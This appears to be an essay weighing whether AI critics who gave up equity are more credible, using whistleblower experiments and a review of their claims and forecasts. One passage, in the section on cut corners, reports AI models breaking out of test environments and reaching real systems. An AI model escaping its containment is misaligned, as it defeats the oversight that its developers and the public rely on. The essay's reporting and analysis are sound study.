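Audiences seem to respond to sacrifice. In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people decide whom to learn from partly by watching for *credibility-enhancing displays*, actions a person would be unlikely to take if she didn't hold the belief she professes. Someone who says a wild mushroom is safe and then eats it is more convincing than someone who only says so.

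A sincere person may lose nothing by making a display like this. Eating the mushroom seems dangerous only to someone who doesn't believe it is safe. Similarly, a researcher who predicts that AI will make savings worthless by 2035 and stops paying into her pension gives up nothing she expects to miss, but her friends still learn that she believes her prediction.

Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested Henrich's idea in 2018 on a campaign to promote solar panels in 58 American towns. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more residents than organisers who had not. Organisers keen enough to install panels may also have been better recruiters, which would exaggerate the effect. But the researchers found the same pattern in survey experiments that randomly varied whether an organiser had installed panels. The effect came from what participants thought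 the organiser believed, so acting on one's own advice seems to persuade people by convincing them that the speaker is sincere.

Hall, Cohen and colleagues reported in 2015 that costly religious commitments also made people seem more trustworthy, even to followers of a different religion. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded readers when he argued, against his own interest, that prosecutors needed more power, but had little success when he argued that they needed less.

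None of these experiments tested whether the persuasive speaker was right. An organiser with panels on her own roof will probably convince her neighbours even if their street is too shady for solar power to save them money. Religion provides the clearest evidence that people make great sacrifices for false beliefs. People have given up their money, and sometimes their lives, for faiths that contradict one another, so many of them must have been wrong.

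The solar experiments also suggest that audiences may overreact to sacrifices by AI critics. A homeowner with panels has seen her own electricity bills, so if she sincerely says the panels save money, she is probably right. People who are used to trusting sincere neighbours about panels may extend the same trust to a sincere researcher's forecast of human extinction, even though sincerity is much weaker evidence that such a forecast is correct. No published experiment appears to have tested this by showing people the same AI warning from someone who gave up equity and from someone who did not.

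### How repayment weakens the signal

If the high price of speaking keeps many accurate critics quiet, donors or governments could reimburse part of it. More people would then speak, but their willingness to do so would be weaker evidence of their sincerity.

The group of 1,000 can illustrate how the trade-off might work. It now consists of people who would like to make an accusation, and the rates at which they make one are again invented.

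| Share of the loss repaid | Sincere people who speak | Insincere people who speak | True accusations | False accusations | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 3 | 43 | 30 | 58% |
| Half | 210 | 18 | 130 | 98 | 57% |
| All | 420 | 120 | 276 | 264 | 51% |

Repaying half the loss triples the number of true accusations and makes each accusation only slightly less credible. Repaying all of it doubles the number of true accusations again, but a listener can then learn little from the fact that somebody spoke. On these figures, the loss of credibility matters little, because the sacrifice raised it by only 10 points to begin with. The additional false accusations are a bigger problem, since somebody has to check them and the people they accuse may suffer in the meantime.

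One proposal made after the OpenAI story broke was for donors to cover half of what whistleblowers lost. Its author argued that giving up the other half would still be a costly signal of integrity. The author also suggested an annual prize of perhaps $100,000 for people in AI who had made a personal sacrifice to keep their integrity, with investigators checking candidates' stories first. The prize would hardly weaken the signal, because a one in ten chance of winning would be worth at most $10,000, far less than the $875,000 that refusing to sign might have cost the employee in the earlier example.

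The timing and publicity of compensation also affect how strongly a refusal signals sincerity. If donors had surprised Kokotajlo with $1 million after he refused to sign, his refusal would have been just as good a sign of sincerity, because he hadn't expected the money. But the next person to refuse would have expected similar compensation, so that refusal would have been a weaker sign. If donors paid critics in secret, audiences would still credit the critics with sacrifices they had not made.

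### Experiments on protection and rewards

Bigus and Momsen (2023) report in *Whistleblowing*, a survey of the law and economics, that in theory rewards strengthen incentives to expose misconduct but can also have unwanted side effects. Protecting whistleblowers can also have unwanted side effects, such as the false reports in Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider's laboratory experiment.

A separate experiment with 147 students at the University of Hamburg shows how large this effect can be. A student playing a manager could embezzle money at a third player's expense. An employee saw what the manager did and could make a true or false report, after which the manager could reward the employee or take some of her money. In one version, the manager knew who had reported and could retaliate. In another, reports were anonymous and the employee could not lose money after making one.

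With no protection, employees reported 72% of embezzling managers and 13% of honest ones. With full protection, the figures rose to 89% and 54%. If half of all managers had embezzled in both versions, a report would have been true 85% of the time without protection and 62% of the time with it. Protection also had a large benefit, cutting the share of managers who embezzled from 41% to 8%. Most reports under full protection were false, partly because so few managers embezzled.

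The false reports came mostly from how the protection worked. Reporting guaranteed that an employee would not lose money, so one who feared her manager had a reason to accuse him even if he had done nothing wrong. A fund that paid AI researchers only after they criticised a company would create the same temptation.

Rewards could also put off the people they are meant to encourage. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) asked whether the public would see paid whistleblowers as "greedy snitches" rather than heroes. In their experiment, a manager could break the law to benefit everyone in a small firm, at the expense of six players who represented the public. Employees who reported the manager lost money in some versions and earned money in others. In some versions, the public could also send employees a smiling or frowning face. They found that rewards made employees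 more likely to report and did little to weaken the motives that came from expecting public approval or disapproval.

Outside the laboratory, paying people to report has sometimes backfired. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. When employees knew that absent colleagues might face penalties, an offer of money made them less willing to report, which Fiorin attributes to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others. AI researchers may feel the same aversion to being paid for criticising a former team if the criticism could harm their friends on it.

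A reward that is too small can also do harm. In an accounting experiment publicised by Florida Atlantic University, people offered a reward that seemed smaller than the risks of reporting fraud were much less likely to report it than people who had not heard of a reward. The plan to match half of a critic's losses could have the same effect. An employee who was ready to give up $2 million on principle might hear the offer and start thinking about the $1 million she would still lose. But the experiment concerned ordinary fraud, and people who have already decided to resign over the future of humanity may not react the same way.

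### What a fund should pay for

The most successful American whistleblower rewards depend on proof. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of corporate frauds in industries where the act applied and 14% elsewhere, as Butler and colleagues recount. Research on up to 1,168 whistleblowers under the act estimated that they lost an average of about $6,500 a year in long-term income and could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 21 years of that loss. On average, then, these whistleblowers may make no financial sacrifice, but courts don't need a sacrifice to judge their claims because they can examine the evidence.

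*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, a theoretical analysis, notes that false reports have not been a major problem in several US reward programmes. In its model, severe retaliation calls for larger rewards, which in turn require tougher penalties for false reports. This works only if courts are accurate enough. Otherwise, honest people risk punishment and dishonest ones may collect rewards.

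A fund for AI critics could follow this model for checkable claims, such as whether a company ran a safety test it said it had run, but not for most criticism of AI companies. No court can rule on whether releasing an AI model was reckless, and a panel appointed by donors would probably favour critics who agreed with the donors.

A better plan for that kind of criticism would be to compensate people who refuse to sign a non-disparagement agreement, whether or not they go on to criticise the company. simeon_c proposed something close to this for Kokotajlo. A contented former employee could claim the money as easily as an angry one, so nobody would earn anything by making an accusation. If the fund covered the whole loss, refusing to sign would no longer prove that anyone was sincere. But far more former employees would be free to speak, and outsiders who knew they were free could learn something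 from those who chose to say nothing.

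## How the claims of critics who paid have held up

Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jacob Coxon all gave up equity or risked it, which is good evidence that they meant what they said. Finding out whether they were right requires checking their claims one at a time, and some are much easier to check than others. Anyone can read a contract or compare a headcount with a list of names, but people may argue for years about whether a company has a reckless culture, and a forecast can't be checked before its date.

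### Claims that documents can settle

The documents that Vox published confirmed Kokotajlo's best-known claim, that OpenAI made departing staff choose between their vested equity and a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's units, which doesn't contradict him. Once the documents were public, readers no longer needed his sacrifice as evidence for this claim, because even those who distrusted him could look up the clause.

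He was less accurate about his own equity, because in May 2024 he described a threat as a loss.

Aschenbrenner said he had warned OpenAI's board in a memo that the company's security was weak. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology, and that the company had told its staff and board but not the public. OpenAI disputed Aschenbrenner's description of its security and said it had dealt with the breach and informed the board before he joined. The break-in makes his warning more plausible, but it doesn't show how good the defences were when he wrote the memo, which does not appear to be public.

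The length of Coxon's time at Anthropic is disputed. He told Mills he had worked there for four months. The technology blogger paddo relays a news report that he joined in July 2026, which would mean about two months, and adds that some critics say six weeks (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, suspects that the false figures came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). An employment record would settle the matter. The length of his stay affects how much Coxon could have seen at Anthropic, but not what he could have learned at OpenAI, where he spent most of his three years in the industry.

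### Nearly half of the safety staff

In August 2024 Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, and that only about 16 remained, a loss of about 47%. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named ten people who had left, including Jan Leike and the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. If all ten belonged to the group of 30, they made up a third of it. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had also left that spring, which brings the share to 40%. So the estimate was at least close, although nobody seems to have published a second count.

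An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial, but gave no figure of its own. The company could fairly have objected to the choice of group. Some of the researchers who stayed had moved to other teams where they did similar work, and other employees worked on the safety of existing products. If 60 people worked on existing products, the 14 departures were about 16% of everyone working on safety. Both percentages could be correct, but someone who read only the headline might have thought OpenAI had lost half of all its safety staff.

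The count also can't show why people left. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for all of them, but suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it. Schulman, who moved to Anthropic, wrote at the time that he was not leaving because OpenAI lacked support for safety research, and that its leaders were committed to it. He may have been polite to a former employer, but his statement is better evidence of his reasons than Kokotajlo's suspicion.

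### Judgements about conduct and culture

Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what could be published. Two months later Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, resigned and gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons, though he thought some limits were reasonable for a company. His account supports Kokotajlo's claim that restrictions existed. Whether they were excessive is a matter of judgement, and outsiders would have to see the papers OpenAI held back to make it.

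Another of his charges is even harder to test. In a letter that August, Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote that OpenAI's objections to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, "do not seem in good faith". OpenAI said they had misrepresented its position. A company that opposes a bill because it dislikes regulation may make the same public arguments as one that thinks the bill is badly written.

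Coxon's main accusation, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, is also a judgement. His claim about what people inside the companies think is more testable. He said that those building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who say so in private choose milder words for the press.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls his statement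 "unprompted", although he was answering Coxon's post.

Hubinger confirmed that serious people at Anthropic hold the fear that Coxon described. He did not quite confirm the date, since Coxon had written about 2030 and a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. He also did not say that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and his phrase "trying its best" suggests he thought otherwise. His most valuable statement was probably that there is no plan, because he runs the work in question and would know, and his employer had little to gain from his saying so.

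Others partly agreed. According to paddo, two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the time called for "extreme caution". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but they differed over the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, while Amodei had just written that slowing down "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In its official statement, Anthropic said only that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. OpenAI declined several news outlets' requests for comment.

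The evidence on whether executives hide their fears is mixed. Amodei told CBS News, in *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* (2026), that "we need to slow down", and the headline remark fits Coxon's description of the past. But *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a few days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had said publicly that AI was entering a frightening phase. By then, at least some executives had stopped using mild language. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics suspect companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful. That suspicion applies more to a chief executive's general alarm than to Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacks a plan.

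### Cut corners, seen and predicted

Coxon told Mills that racing would force companies to cut corners, but also that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. People who quote only the prediction make it sound like something he witnessed.

He had seen nothing of the kind, which counts in Anthropic's favour, but he was in a poor position to see everything. He had been at the company for a few months and worked on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model. Someone in that job might never learn that a safety team had shortened a test.

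Events since have not settled Coxon's prediction. In the summer of 2026, before he resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Oversight had failed, but that could have happened without a race, and the pauses show that competition had not made it impossible to stop. Anthropic says it puts safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Confirming the prediction would take evidence that the company skipped a step because of a competitor, and three months is a short time for such evidence to surface.

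### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Kokotajlo made his first well-known forecast in 2021, a year before he joined OpenAI and three years before he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises this essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as almost entirely right, but lists some errors. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive. The praise comes from Scott Alexander, who works with him, but the essay is public and dated, so readers can check its predictions themselves. Its accuracy is a better reason to take his later forecasts seriously than his refusal to sign.

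In April 2025 his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo and a co-author compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
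| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The programming forecast was worse than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the forecasters made it. They expected a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. Overall, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so ten months of expected progress took more than 15 months. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

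The forecasters graded their own predictions, but not generously. A different average of the same predictions would have given them 75% at the start, and they explained why they thought it less informative. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an online post from the autumn of 2025, was more favorable, putting the world only about a month behind the scenario. One of the forecasters later wrote in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction and that valuations had roughly caught up.

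Kokotajlo has also moved his dates several times. At the start of 2026 he gave AI an even chance of automating programming by late 2029. He counted programming as automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By April he had moved that date to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which he wrote with Lifland and Halstead, explains that he did so partly because new models could complete longer programming tasks than he had expected. In August he moved his dates slightly earlier again.

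A much larger surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by that month. He and his co-authors now expect that in 2027 a company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

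The estimate does not by itself prove him right. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 times, which would eliminate the five-month lead. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. Even though he was already known for expecting fast progress, his model has a problem if it gave a probability of under 4% to something that then apparently happened. He overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, and his model underestimated it in August 2026.

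His 2024 forecast of a 50% chance of AI as capable as people by 2027 still has a year to run. The group's latest estimate of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 is between 35% and 65%, so his forecast looks reasonable again. The outcome won't show whether the forecast was good, because a 50% chance is compatible with either result. His 70% estimate of the chance of catastrophe has no deadline that has passed, and nothing by December 2026 can confirm or refute it.

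Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been less accurate so far. He published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. Chinese models with freely available weights were only three to six months behind, and far cheaper. AI revenue was also lower than he had projected. The scorecard treats as undecided his prediction that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, which METR's November estimate makes more likely. His forecast of a formal US government AGI project had not come true, but its deadline had not passed.

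### Marcus on Coxon's timing

Marcus accepted much of what Coxon said about the companies. In *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026), written on the night of the resignation, he called Coxon's thread a plausible first-hand account of dangerous thinking at two leading laboratories, but thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do any time soon. Two days later he added that some of Coxon's claims were true and others speculative, and that Coxon was in a position to speak to only some of them. Three years in the industry qualify a person to describe what colleagues believe, but not to predict how a war between people and machines would go.

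Marcus and Coxon disagree about how fast AI will improve and about whether very capable AI would wipe out humanity. METR's estimate counts against Marcus on the first. On the second, Marcus wrote that he had never seen a sophisticated account of how an AI with superior intelligence and a motive would manage to kill every last person, and that Coxon had not offered one. Faster progress doesn't answer that objection, so Coxon could be right about the arrival of superhuman systems and still be wrong about what would follow.

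Coxon's prediction was also vague. He wrote that AI systems would "soon" be able to hack anything and transform any field overnight. The break-ins of that summer are a step in that direction, but he gave no date and did not define "anything", so nobody can say when the prediction has failed.

### Critics who gave up nothing

Oliver Habryka had no equity at stake when he claimed that Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement agreements, and readers could not see his evidence. His claim still held up as well as Kokotajlo's about OpenAI.

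Leike made no known financial sacrifice when he left OpenAI. The company had publicly promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but he said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Fortune soon reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received that share. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures, so his claim is well supported but unproven.

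The organisers of the LessWrong appeal guessed from a lack of replies that OpenAI had left many former staff bound by non-disparagement agreements, and they were probably wrong. Kelsey Piper, who had asked the people concerned, was more accurate. Neither she nor the organisers had paid anything or had anything at stake, so access to the facts explains the difference.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which members of the public submitted predictions through a project called AI Digest. As Lifland and Kokotajlo relate, the respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench, a programming test, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Kokotajlo's group also overestimated progress on SWE-bench in *AI 2027*, but its forecast of OpenAI's revenue was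 within about 10%. The dates and companies differ, so the comparison is rough and gives little reason to think that people who risk their equity forecast better in general.

### Too few claims for an accuracy rate

A single accuracy rate would be a poor summary of how the claims of critics who paid have held up. If someone found six settled claims and five were correct, the rate would be 83%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 36% to almost 100%. The rate would also depend on how the person counted claims. *AI 2027* contains dozens of predictions, and counting each one would make Kokotajlo's record mostly a record of his forecasts about benchmarks and revenue.

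More claims from the same three men would not fix this. They are the ones who became famous, and Kokotajlo became famous partly because the documents proved him right. A former employee who refused to sign and then made a foolish accusation may have attracted no attention. Others may have refused and said nothing. The claims critics make in public are also the ones they feel surest of, or the ones journalists find interesting.

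Corroboration can support an accusation more strongly than the accuser's sacrifice can. In the earlier example, an accusation started with a 48% chance of being true, and no sacrifice could raise that above 60%. Suppose instead that a colleague examines the evidence for herself and is three times as likely to confirm a true accusation as a false one. Her confirmation raises the chance to 73%, even if neither she nor the accuser has given up any money.

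A colleague's agreement adds support only if she has evidence of her own. When Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superhuman AI, he was reporting on work that he leads. But when he put the chance of extinction above 10%, he was probably drawing on many of the same arguments and conversations as Coxon, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. The same is true of Marks and Benton. A single dated record of a skipped safety check would be stronger evidence for Coxon's prediction about cut corners than another hundred colleagues who share his fear.
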